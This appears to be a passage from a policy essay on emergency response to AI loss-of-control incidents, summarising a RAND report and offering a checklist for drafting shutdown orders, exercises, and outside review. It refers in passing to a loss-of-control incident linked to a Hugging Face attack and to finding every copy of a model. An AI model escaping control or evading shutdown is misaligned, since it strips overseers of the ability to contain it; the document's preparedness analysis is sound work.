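The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments, developers and others agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that developers write procedures for passing warnings up to senior staff, practise them regularly, and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. It says governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

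A written procedure might have made OpenAI's staff investigate the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack instead of letting testing resume. But Somani and colleagues do not settle what the threshold should be, and a vague one would leave staff with the same uncertainty.

An exercise would be most useful if it tested the steps most likely to fail. The agency could try to reach a data centre's operator at night, find every copy of a model, and ask a hospital to work without its AI system for a day. The exercise should also include false alarms, so that officials practise lifting an order as well as giving one.

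### A checklist for drafters

- *Graduated measures.* Does each more drastic measure require stronger evidence? Does the official have to explain why a milder one would not work?
- *Expiry.* Does the order lapse within days unless someone outside the executive approves it? Do renewals require fresh evidence and, eventually, a larger majority? What must the operator show before restarting the system?
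- *Outside review.* Can a court and independent technical experts examine the evidence quickly, including secret evidence, and can the court suspend the order? Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor NC12 guarantees this.
- *Compensation.* Who pays if the alarm was false? Does a company lose its claim if it concealed a problem or ignored a warning?
- *Exercises.* Do officials, developers, data centres and essential services rehearse a shutdown at least once a year? Does someone outside the agency check that they have fixed the faults they found?
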